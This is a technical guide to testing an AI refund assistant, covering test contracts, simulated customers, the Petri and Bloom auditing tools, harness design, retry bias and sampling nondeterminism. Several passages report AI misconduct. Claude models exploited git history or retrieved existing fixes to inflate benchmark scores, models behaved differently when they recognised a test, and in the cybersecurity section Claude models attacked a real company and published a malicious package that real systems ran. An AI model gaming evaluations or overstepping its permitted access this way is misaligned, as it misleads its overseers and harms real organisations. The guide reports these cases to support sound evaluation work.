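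Part of the rise is expected, because OpenAI revised the Model Spec after it trained the older models. GPT-5 Thinking, which received the highest score, was also the grader. Ahmed and colleagues had found that two of their three judges slightly favoured their own answers. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by real use. The prompts also leave out adversarial and agentic cases. Comparing the 89% here with the 76% in SpecEval can't show progress, because the prompts, graders and version of the specification all differ.

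Both audits depended on developers publishing a specification. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should also report how closely their models follow it and how they ensure adherence.

### Properties and boundary cases

The shop can generate many of its test inputs with ordinary code. In property-based testing, the tester writes a generator, which produces random valid inputs, and a property that must hold for all of them. Huo and colleagues consider property-based testing a useful foundation for testing agents.

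For the refund assistant, the generator could choose a price, a delivery date, any earlier refunds and the state of the order record. Code then creates a matching fake order, and a template or a model writes the customer's message. The property for clause B is that approvals for the order never total more than 100 euros. The code created the order, so it already has the facts needed to check this.

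When an ordinary program fails such a test, the testing software usually simplifies the input step by step as long as the failure persists, leaving the developer with a small example. A generative model may pass on a simplified input by luck, so the tester has to run each version several times.

Random generation is poor at finding boundaries. If the generator picks amounts evenly between 0.01 and 200 euros, it will produce exactly 100 euros once in 20,000 inputs. Testers therefore add boundary cases by hand:

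| Input | What the contract requires |
|---|---|
| 99.99 or 100 euros, no earlier refunds | Clause B permits approval |
| 100.01 euros | No approval |
| 40.01 euros, after an approval of 60 euros on the same order | No approval |
| Three items at 33.34 euros each | At most two approvals |
| The lookup fails, finds no order or returns an out-of-date record | Escalate, name the missing record and approve nothing |
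| A 140-euro coat, and a customer who insists for ten turns and then asks for two refunds of 70 euros | Approvals never total more than 100 euros |

The first row exposes a gap in the contract. Clause B permits approval at 99.99 euros but doesn't require it, so an assistant that escalates every request could satisfy clauses A to C perfectly. If the shop wants the assistant to settle small claims, the contract needs another clause with a minimum rate for settling them.

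Testing the insistent customer case takes a full conversation. Even a small chance that the model gives in at each turn adds up over ten turns, and that chance may also rise as pressure from earlier messages builds up.

Huo and colleagues also recommend metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between outputs. For example, the assistant should make the same decision about a torn coat whether the customer is polite or rude. The tester can detect a difference without knowing the right decision. But because the assistant's decisions can vary even when the input is the same, the tester has to compare approval rates over many runs of each version instead of comparing one pair of replies.

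Results from boundary cases belong in a separate report. Few customers ask for exactly 100.01 euros, and mixing these cases into the sample of real requests would distort the pass rate for clause D.

### What coverage can mean

For ordinary software, testers often measure coverage as the share of code that a test suite executes. This measure is of little use for a language model, because nearly the same code runs for every request. Huo and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted standard for deciding when an agent has been tested enough. They suggest counting patterns of tool use, kinds of prompt and sequences of actions, among other things.

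The shop could start with its four clauses and the six pairs they form, since some requests bring two clauses into conflict. It could then add each tool the assistant can call, several conversation lengths and each language its customers use. Four states of the order record, three ranges of amount, three conversation lengths, five languages and two kinds of customer (calm and insistent) give 360 combinations. Testers often reduce the number of tests by covering every pair of values at least once, which takes at least 20 tests here and probably not many more. This can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a long conversation in Polish about an out-of-date record.

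With larger specifications, even testing every pair becomes impractical. Zhang and colleagues started from 3,307 values, which form about 5.5 million pairs, and sampled 150,000 of them, less than 3%. Guo and Wolfe covered every section of the Model Spec that concerns text, but with fewer than three prompts per clause on average.

Testing every combination on such a list provides no evidence about inputs outside it. If the list omits Hungarian, for example, an assistant that approves everything when a customer writes in Hungarian can get the same perfect score as one that doesn't. Each listed combination also needs more than one trial, because the assistant's replies vary.

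The shop can at least estimate how much its list leaves out. If staff read 300 randomly chosen real requests and 12 don't fit any combination on it, about 4% of traffic lies outside the list. Those 12 requests are also a good source of new categories.

### Simulated users

Testing whole conversations requires a customer who replies. This is usually a simulated user, a second model with instructions such as "you want to return a coat and you do not have the receipt". τ-bench, a widely used customer-service benchmark with airline and retail tasks, works this way.

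Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with 451 people and compared them with 31 simulators, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people.

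The conversations suggest why. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. Simulators tended to give names and order numbers immediately and rarely accused the agent of anything. Models that other researchers had trained to imitate users did no better. One sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. A trial where this happens should not count towards the pass rate, and neither should one in a broken environment.

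Simulators are hard to fix with a better prompt. When Zhou and colleagues added their findings to a simulator's prompt, some of its behaviours became more human, but its overall similarity score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Simulated users can make a test harder as well as easier. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) varied the simulator while keeping GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks, and success ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then grouped 18 tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs, and had people take the user's role. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulator. On tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

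Part of the first difference is probably an artefact, because tasks picked for scoring zero in five runs will tend to do better in later runs. This effect can't easily explain the second difference, since 60% was already below the benchmark average. But there were only three tasks at each level. These differences mostly don't show in the overall averages, which were 50% with the simulator, by design, and 45.2% with people.

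The simulator's error also depended on who the customer was. Among American participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's results were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A shop that tests only with simulated customers could therefore miss that its assistant serves some customers worse than others.

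Zhou and colleagues recommend running broad comparisons with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks. The people in both studies were playing a role and had no money at stake, so a customer who has lost 90 euros may be more persistent than they were.

### Petri and Bloom

Some tools automate the whole process, from writing a scenario to scoring the conversation. Anthropic launched one such tool, Petri, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tester writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. An auditor model then invents the details, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception.

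Petri explores a wide range of behaviour, whereas Bloom measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. Bloom works in four stages:

1. An agent studies a description of the behaviour, which for the shop might be "grants a refund above the limit when the customer applies pressure".
2. It writes scenarios that could bring the behaviour out.
3. It plays out each scenario, simulating the user and the tools, until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
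4. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10.

The main result is the elicitation rate, usually the share of conversations that score at least 7. This does not measure how often ordinary customers would encounter the behaviour, because the agent is trying to produce it and stops when it succeeds.

Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten models, each instructed to show a behavioural quirk. Bloom distinguished nine of them from the same model without the instruction. The tenth was instructed to promote itself, but the ordinary model did so about as much. The result depended heavily on which model played the user. For one quirk, the instructed and ordinary models differed by about 1 point when GPT-5 played the user and by about 6 points with other models.

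Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) includes 181 seed instructions. Its absolute scores depend on how many of those seeds could bring out a given behaviour, a mix that Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary". Anthropic also tried to make the scenarios more realistic, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently. A classifier now flags implausible messages for the auditor to rewrite, and the researchers rewrote seeds that had left too much for the auditor to invent. Together, the two changes reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%.

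The scenarios are still far from realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) showed models a Petri transcript and a real one and asked which was more realistic. The models would choose Petri's half the time if the two were indistinguishable. They chose it 14% of the time for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. The comparison may exaggerate the problem slightly, because a dramatic but genuine conversation could also look odd beside everyday ones.

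In the first remedy, the auditor drafts four versions of each message. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft, the auditor revises it twice, and the copy picks the most realistic result. The four figures rose to 23%, 26%, 7% and 6%. The second remedy, DISH, runs the tested model inside a real coding tool such as Claude Code, so the system prompt and tool definitions are genuine. On coding scenarios, this raised the figure for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, but the other models stayed at 3% or below.

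Making the conversations more realistic made them drift from what the seeds were meant to test, especially with GPT-5.5, whose criticism mentioned the test's goal only 9% of the time. More realistic audits drew more worrying behaviour from three of the models but less from GPT-5.5, so a tester cannot correct for unrealistic scenarios by assuming that real behaviour is worse.

The shop has an easier task than a general auditor. It can run the assistant with its real prompt and tools on a copy of its order database, so a model has to simulate only the customer, not the order or the lookup result. The shop can then compare the simulated customer's messages with real ones. It should also check that each conversation reached the situation it was meant to test. If the simulated customer accepts the first refusal, the trial doesn't show how the assistant handles pressure.

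## Running and recording a trial

A trial needs a customer, an order record, a working copy of the assistant and something to judge the result. The harness is the software that sets these up, then runs, records and grades the trial. A fault in the harness can make a good assistant fail or a bad one pass, and the pass rate alone won't reveal the fault.

### One trial, step by step

In one of the boundary cases, a customer asks for 40.01 euros on an order that has already had a refund of 60 euros, so clause B forbids approval. A trial of this case has eight steps:

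1. The harness resets the environment. It restores a clean copy of the order database and clears anything the assistant remembers from earlier conversations. Without this step, one trial can affect the next.
2. It loads the fixtures, the prepared data that the case needs, such as the order and the earlier refund. If the earlier refund fails to load, the assistant may correctly approve 40.01 euros and get a failing grade for it.
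3. It starts the system under test. If the test copy lacks the code that escalates large approvals, the tester is measuring a system that no customer uses.
4. A simulated customer makes the request, and the assistant replies and calls its tools. If the refund tool still points to the real payment service, a failed test costs the shop money.
5. The harness stops the trial when the conversation ends or reaches a limit. Inspect, a harness from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), offers limits on time, messages, tokens and cost, as UK AISI's *Running Evals* explains. A limit of three messages would cut off a persistent customer too early.
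6. It saves the trace, the complete record of messages, tool calls and results. Many failures are visible only there, as Huo and colleagues point out. If the assistant approves a refund and then changes its mind, the final reply looks fine.
7. It grades the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. The assistant may write that it has refused after already calling the refund tool, so the grader for clause B should check the database.
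8. It cleans up by closing programs and deleting temporary files. Leftover programs use up memory until later trials start to crash.

State that leaks between trials is especially harmful because it makes the trials dependent on each other. Suppose a tester runs twenty trials of the same request, in which a customer with no earlier refunds asks for 60 euros back for a damaged lamp. The assistant approves the first request. If the harness doesn't reset the database, the second trial starts with 60 euros already approved, so the assistant escalates, and it does the same in the remaining eighteen. All nineteen escalations follow from the first approval, but the results make the assistant look overcautious.

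State leaked from earlier trials can also raise scores. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the record of changes to a project's code) from those trials.

The harness needs testing too. The shop could replace the assistant with a script that approves everything, which should fail clause B, and then with one that escalates everything, which should pass it. If both scripts get the same grade, the harness is broken.

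### What to record

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, recommends keeping full logs of both the tested model and any model that grades it. Evaluators should also record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all relevant settings. A record for one trial of the refund assistant might look like this:

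| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Trial | Case B-017, trial 3 of 20, final test run |
| Date | 2 December 2026, 14:05 UTC |
| Model | Snapshot of 14 October 2026 |
| Provider and serving software | The model's developer; software version not disclosed |
| System prompt and tool definitions | Versions 31 and 12, full text stored |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.7, top-p 1; provider offers no seed |
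| Reasoning effort | Medium |
| Contract, fixtures, harness, graders | Versions 1.3, 8, 5.0 and 2.2 |
| Simulated customer | Model snapshot of 3 September 2026, instructions version 5 |
| Reason for stopping | Customer ended the conversation |
| Errors and retries | None |
| Grades | A pass, B pass, C not applicable, D pass |

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model. A general product name is not enough to identify the version tested, because the provider may move that name to a newer version. Reasoning effort controls how much reasoning a model does before answering. The seed and decoding settings affect how the software samples each reply.

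The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with different context lengths (how much text it can take in) or numerical precision. A software bug can also degrade the model a provider serves, and the problem may not show up in an overall score. If the serving software is unknown, recording the date of each trial at least lets the tester check whether results changed after a certain day.

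The first field includes the run's purpose, so that nobody later mixes debugging runs with final results. Song uses two kinds of document to avoid repeating the other details in every record. A release manifest lists the versions deployed together, and each trial's run manifest links to it and adds the inputs, tool responses and trace.

Some traces are detailed enough to run again. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) released 10,056 agent sessions in which every model call includes its full messages, tool definitions, settings and timestamps, so another program can send the same requests without inventing any content. At this level of detail, the shop's traces would also contain customers' names and addresses, which the shop should remove before storing the traces.

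### Live tools, simulated tools and replay

With live tools, the assistant calls the services it would use in production. Only live tools can expose a recent change in those services, such as new error messages from the order service. But their answers also change over time. If a parcel was delivered 29 days ago on Monday, it was delivered 31 days ago on Wednesday, so the correct decision on its return may change between two runs of the same test. The shop also can't let a test make real payments.

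A simulated tool is a program or model that imitates the service. It can answer requests nobody has made before, but its answers may be unrealistic. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark with 50 real interactions, half of them failures, starting each comparison from the same state. Simulators built from documentation alone returned generic error messages. Simulators built after exploring the real tools' behaviour reproduced the specific error codes and formats, and scored about three times as high on two measures of text similarity. The difference matters for clause C because an assistant may recognise a failure from a plain "lookup failed" message but not from the empty list that the real service returns.

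A model that simulates a tool can also lose track of what has already happened. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests such simulators by asking a model to predict the result of each action and checking the prediction against an answer that code can verify.

Replay reuses the results of an earlier run. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records an agent at each point where it calls the model, calls a tool or decides what to do next. In full replay, each of these points returns its recorded output, so the run is the same each time and needs no model calls. Replaying the paper's six recorded incidents took 3.5 milliseconds.

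In one of those incidents, an agent issued a refund whose amount came from the order number. The fix was a cap in the refund tool. Full replay can't test this fix, because it returns the recorded refund without running the tool. Cut-point replay lets the tester choose which parts to run live, so the model's recorded request can go to the corrected refund tool, which blocks it. On all six incidents, cut-point tests failed the faulty code and passed the corrected code, while a full-replay test with the same check failed both.

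These incidents are small and use simulated models, and Chawla and Koul wrote the faults, fixes and tests together, so the results mainly show that the mechanism works. Each recording also covers only one input. When the researchers made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, the tests detected 51. Another 110 were impossible to detect from these recordings, mostly because the change had no effect on the recorded input.

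Replay is much less useful for testing a new model because, as with recorded customer conversations, the recording no longer fits once the assistant acts differently. Even harmlessly changing the sequence of steps can cause errors. If the harness returns recorded results in a fixed sequence, an assistant that checks the policy first will receive the order record instead of the policy.

Song solves the ordering problem with stand-in tools that match each call by its arguments and the session's state. These tools still can't answer a call that was never recorded. If the harness drops trials with such calls, the remaining trials are mainly ones where the new model behaved like the old one, which hides the differences the tester wanted to find.

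### Song's four test tiers

Running every test with a real model after every change would be slow and expensive. Song therefore divides testing into four tiers, the last three of which use the same replay harness:

- Tier 1 tests the ordinary code around the model, using canned model responses. The shop can supply the reply "approve, 140 euros" and check that its code escalates.
- Tier 2 runs the real model on 5–15% of the test cases. These include every safety case, every case for the contract under modification, past failures and a few routine requests.
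- Tier 3 runs all the cases, along with generated variations, longer conversations and adversarial inputs.
- Tier 4 compares the new version with the current one on a protected set of cases, before the shop decides whether to release it.

Canned responses make tier 1 fast and let the tester produce rare behaviour on demand. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) notes that getting a real model to perform a specific action, such as calling a particular tool, can take a lot of trial and error.

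In tier 2, Song advises against using a weaker model to save money, because models differ in how well they follow instructions. As with the boundary cases, the tier 2 pass rate is not an estimate for clause D. Song has not tried the tiers on a named model or measured their cost, so how well they work in practice is still unknown. Song also warns that simulators and graders can miss the same problems, and recommends confirming any improvement on a small share of real traffic.

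### Errors, retries and exclusions

When a trial ends without a reply to grade, the tester has to decide whether the assistant or the infrastructure failed. If the simulated customer crashes, the fault lies outside the system under test and the trial is not evidence about the assistant. If the assistant repeats the same lookup until time runs out, the assistant has failed the trial. Errors from the model's provider are harder to classify, because the serving software is part of the system. An outage that customers would also experience counts against the system, but a rate-limit error that occurs only because the harness sent 500 requests at once does not.

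Handling these cases carelessly can reverse a verdict. Suppose the assistant explains its decision correctly 80% of the time on every request, below the 95% that clause D requires. If the harness reruns each failed trial once and keeps the second result, the measured pass rate is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 96%.

Excluding timeouts inflates the pass rate, as does excluding indeterminate grades. If 920 of 1,000 trials pass, 40 fail and 40 time out because the assistant got stuck, the pass rate is 95.8% without the timeouts and 92% when they count as failures.

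UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that even retrying only crashed trials can bias the result, because the inputs that cause crashes get more chances to succeed. The earlier assistant explains 99% of routine decisions and 60% of disputes correctly, and disputes make up a tenth of requests. Suppose half of the dispute trials that would have ended in a wrong explanation run so long that the test machine runs out of memory. Out of 100 dispute trials, 60 pass, 20 fail and 20 crash. If the harness reruns crashed trials until they finish, the measured pass rate for disputes rises from 60% to 60/80, or 75%, and the overall rate rises from 95.1% to 96.6%.

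By default, Inspect stops the whole evaluation when a trial has an error. A tester can instead choose what share of errors to tolerate. Inspect then leaves the errored trials unscored, unless the tester sets it to score them. Inspect also records the errors that led to each retry. A guide from LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, shows how to leave errored runs out of the log and rerun only those examples. This is convenient after a network problem, but the log no longer shows how many runs failed.

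The shop should set its retry rules before the run and log every attempt. If some trials remain unresolved, it can calculate the pass rate twice, counting them first as failures and then as passes. According to Epoch AI, a research group, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in a coding benchmark because of infrastructure difficulties. A model that solved 334 of those 477 would score 70%, but its score on all 500 could be between 66.8% and 71.4%.

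### How much the harness changes the score

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured how computing resources affect results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents carry out technical tasks on a computer. The researchers kept the Claude model, harness and tasks the same but tried six resource settings. The strictest stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended resources, and the loosest had no cap. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strictest setting to 0.5% under the loosest, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

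These gains came partly from fewer crashes and partly from the test becoming easier. Up to three times the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1% but the success rate didn't change significantly, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, because the extra memory let agents use approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, where agents repair open-source software, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

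Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The harness effect on Terminal-Bench is therefore about as large as this chance variation. More trials reduce the effect of chance, but they don't correct for a memory limit that applies to every trial. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups match.

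The agent's access to files and the internet matters even more. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful repairs on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. After Cursor blocked the git history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

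Faults in the harness can also lower a score. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when it expected 96.124991. After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and gave the model less restrictive software to work in, it scored 95%.

A refund assistant needs little memory, so its problems will probably be different. For example, if a simulated order lookup always returns instantly, the trial won't test how the assistant behaves when the real one takes 20 seconds.

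### Cybersecurity tests connected to the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test asked a model to find secret information on a fictional target's machine, and the prompt said the model had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the partner company that built the tests knew this.

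In one test, a fictional target company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the target, found the real company online and attacked it in four runs. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them could have revealed the problem sooner. The shop's harness could run a similar check by trying to contact the real payment service before each trial and stopping if the service responds.

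Anthropic could find the incidents afterwards because the traces had been saved. It reviewed about 141,000 runs and found three incidents, but missed some transcripts that contained a fourth, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of the models' alignment. By September, it had changed its mind and concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

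Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But this kind of behaviour can also occur without a misconfigured harness. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate AISI test in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design and also took unauthorised actions.

The four incidents involved seven runs, none of which validly measures how well a model performs in an isolated environment. A tester would be right to exclude them from the pass rate but should still read the transcripts, because they may reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test.

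## Seeds, decoding settings and why identical requests still differ

The trial record for the refund assistant lists a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 1 and no seed. Testers often set the temperature to 0 or fix a seed, hoping to get the same reply every time. Neither method reliably works, and either can lead them to measure the wrong thing. The way the software picks a single token explains why.

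### One sampling step

Suppose the assistant is about to write its decision, and each of the three permitted words is one token. The software goes through five steps:

1. The model computes a score, called a logit, for each token. Here "escalate" gets 2, "refuse" gets 1 and "approve" gets 0.
2. The software divides every score by the temperature, T.
3. It turns the results into probabilities with the softmax function. If s_i is the score of token i, its probability is p_i = exp(s_i/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T), where the sum runs over all the tokens.
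4. It discards unlikely tokens. In top-p sampling, it starts with the most probable token and works down the list until the probabilities add up to at least p. It drops all the other tokens and rescales the ones it kept.
5. It takes a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of that range contains the number.

At a temperature of 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The probability of "escalate" is therefore 7.39/11.11, or 66.5%. Other temperatures give different probabilities from the same scores:

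| Temperature | Escalate | Refuse | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 77.1% | 18.5% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Software cannot divide by zero, so at temperature 0 it skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

A small change in top-p can have a large effect. At a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, "escalate" and "refuse" together reach 91%, so the software drops "approve" and rescales the other two to 73% and 27%. At a top-p of 0.95, the two fall short of the threshold, so "approve" keeps its 9%. If the customer wants 140 euros, approval would violate clause B, so lowering top-p from 0.95 to 0.9 reduces the model's violations on this request from one in eleven replies to none.

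The order of the steps also matters. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives an example in which the software first narrows the choice to two tokens with top-p, then uses the temperature to choose between them. With the refund scores, a temperature of 2 and a top-p of 0.9, that order rules out "approve". If the software applies the temperature first, "approve" remains available and has an 18.6% chance of being chosen. Two servers can therefore behave differently with the same model and settings.

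### What a seed fixes

The random numbers come from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is determined entirely by its seed, so seed 5 produces the same sequence every time. The seed does not affect the model's scores.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the random number generator returns 0.6650. The boundary between "escalate" and "refuse" lies at 0.6652, so the assistant escalates. On a second run with the same seed, the model computes a score of 1.998 for "escalate" instead of 2. The boundary moves to 0.6648, so the same random number now selects "refuse".

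The rest of the reply then changes too. The generator still supplies the same numbers, but the model is now continuing a refusal, so those numbers select tokens from a different probability distribution. A change of 0.002 in one score gives the customer a different decision and a paragraph justifying it.

A flip is unlikely at any one token, but a reply contains many tokens. If each of 300 tokens had one chance in 2,000 of flipping, about 14% of replies would differ somewhere.

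Greedy decoding removes random sampling, but a small change in scores can still change the output when the top two tokens are nearly tied. If "escalate" scores 2.000 and "refuse" scores 1.999, raising "refuse" by 0.002 reverses the decision. When the best token is far ahead, such small changes don't affect which token is chosen.

### Why the scores change

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three digits would add 4 to 1,000, get 1,004 and store it as 1,000. Adding another 4 would leave it at 1,000 again. If the computer added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and store 1,010.

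*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives a more extreme example with eight numbers that add up to exactly zero. Adding them in different orders on an ordinary computer produced 102 different totals, all very close to zero.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, often with low precision. The widely used 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits. The closest numbers it can represent on either side of 2 are about 1.992 and 2.016, so a single rounding can change a score by more than the 0.002 in the refund example. A 32-bit format keeps about seven digits, which makes flips much rarer, but it takes twice the memory and usually runs more slowly.

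A computer that always added numbers in the same order would always make the same rounding errors, so rounding alone does not explain why the same request gives different results. Thinking Machines Lab argues that one common explanation is mostly wrong for language models, namely that results differ because the parallel cores of a graphics processor (GPU) may finish their work in an unpredictable order. When a GPU repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results are bit-for-bit identical. Some GPU operations depend on which core finishes first, but generating text with a language model normally uses none of them.

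According to Thinking Machines Lab, identical requests get different outputs mainly because the number of requests that the server handles together varies. Servers group requests into batches to use their hardware efficiently. In a large batch, each core can add up a whole list of numbers by itself. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each list among several cores and then combines their partial sums. This changes the order of the additions, which changes how the results are rounded.

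A calculation is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on what else the server is processing. Standard GPU software mostly lacks this property. In one demonstration, researchers multiplied a single row of numbers by a matrix, then repeated the calculation with that row in a batch of 2,048. The row's result should mathematically be the same both times, but some values differed by as much as 1,669. The example uses large positive and negative numbers that nearly cancel, which magnifies the rounding errors.

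If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would produce identical replies, but the shop controls only its own request. If more people use the service at noon than at midnight, the batch is larger at noon and the assistant's scores may change slightly. Servers that run on ordinary processors instead of GPUs have the same problem.

How the server divides up a request can also affect the output. Many servers store their calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another request starts the same way. The refund assistant has the same system prompt in every trial, so the server may process it from scratch in the first trial and reuse the stored results in later ones. Unless the software prevents it, this can change the order of the additions.

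Before attributing different outputs to rounding, a tester should compare the complete requests in the two trial records. A system prompt that includes the current time changes on every run. A simulated customer may also word the same complaint differently each time.

### Making a server deterministic

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

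All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight replies can account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so most of the differences must have arisen later.

The researchers then replaced the kernels, the small programs that run individual GPU operations, with batch-invariant versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, they also fixed the size of the pieces the software splits the work into, so a list of 1,000 items always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, no matter how many cores are free. With the new kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

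Determinism made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the researchers improved its attention kernel.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports that developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, built on these kernels and reduced the average slowdown to about 34%. They ran each test 50 times with Qwen3-8B. The normal mode gave three or four different outputs when they sent the same prompt in batches of different sizes, and as many as 18 with prompts that shared a long opening. The deterministic mode gave one output in every test.

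One of their fixes shows how a stranger's request can affect the shop's. SGLang processes long prompts in chunks, which in this example hold up to 8,192 tokens. If two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive together, the first leaves room for 2,192 tokens of the second, so where SGLang cuts the second prompt depends on the length of the first. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts only at multiples of 2,048, so the first chunk includes 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and the rest wait.

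SGLang also makes seeds work at temperatures above 0. Its developers found that the standard sampling function was not deterministic under batching, even with stable scores. In their replacement, the seed determines a random amount of noise for each token, so the same request with the same seed always gets the same noise. The software adds the noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. Because the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, the software picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. For example, noise of −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37 would turn the refund scores of 2, 1 and 0 into 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, so the assistant would refuse.

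LMSYS recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, because it is still much slower than normal serving. The first release did not support mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only part of the network, and it needed further work to run across more than two GPUs. Batch invariance does not guarantee the same result on different hardware or with a different software version, so a tester who wants to replay a run next year has to keep the same hardware and software version.

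### When rounding changes a verdict

Differences between replies matter to a conformance test only if they affect a grade. The 1,000 replies included 80 versions of Feynman's biography, which first diverge where some give his birthplace as Queens and others as New York City. Queens is part of New York City, so a grader checking his birthplace would pass all 1,000 replies at that point.

Many of the changes should cancel out in the overall pass rate. Suppose the shop repeats a test of 1,000 requests at temperature 0 and rounding changes the grade of 20 replies. If each change is equally likely to help or hurt, the pass rate will typically move by about half a percentage point. This can still reverse the verdict on clause D if the assistant's pass rate is very close to 95%.

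Hard clauses are more sensitive to differences between runs, since a single approval of 140 euros violates clause B. Small differences also have more time to grow in a long agent task. If the model checks the order record first in one run and asks the customer a question in another, the two runs soon contain different information, and the model's later decisions may reasonably differ.

Longer outputs tend to vary more for the same reason. Microsoft warns that responses generally become less deterministic when a request allows more output tokens, even with a fixed seed. A test that generates only the decision will therefore look more stable than one that also generates a long explanation. With a limit of 100 tokens, the Feynman experiment would have shown no variation.

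### What model providers offer

A team that sends requests to a commercial model through the provider's API cannot install new kernels. It depends on the settings the provider offers, and providers have been withdrawing several of these.

OpenAI has deprecated its seed setting. Where the setting still works, OpenAI promises only a "best effort" at reproducible output in its API reference *Create chat completion*. Google Cloud makes the same limited promise for its seed setting. OpenAI recommends its newer Responses API for new projects, but a developer complains in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that Responses has no seed setting.

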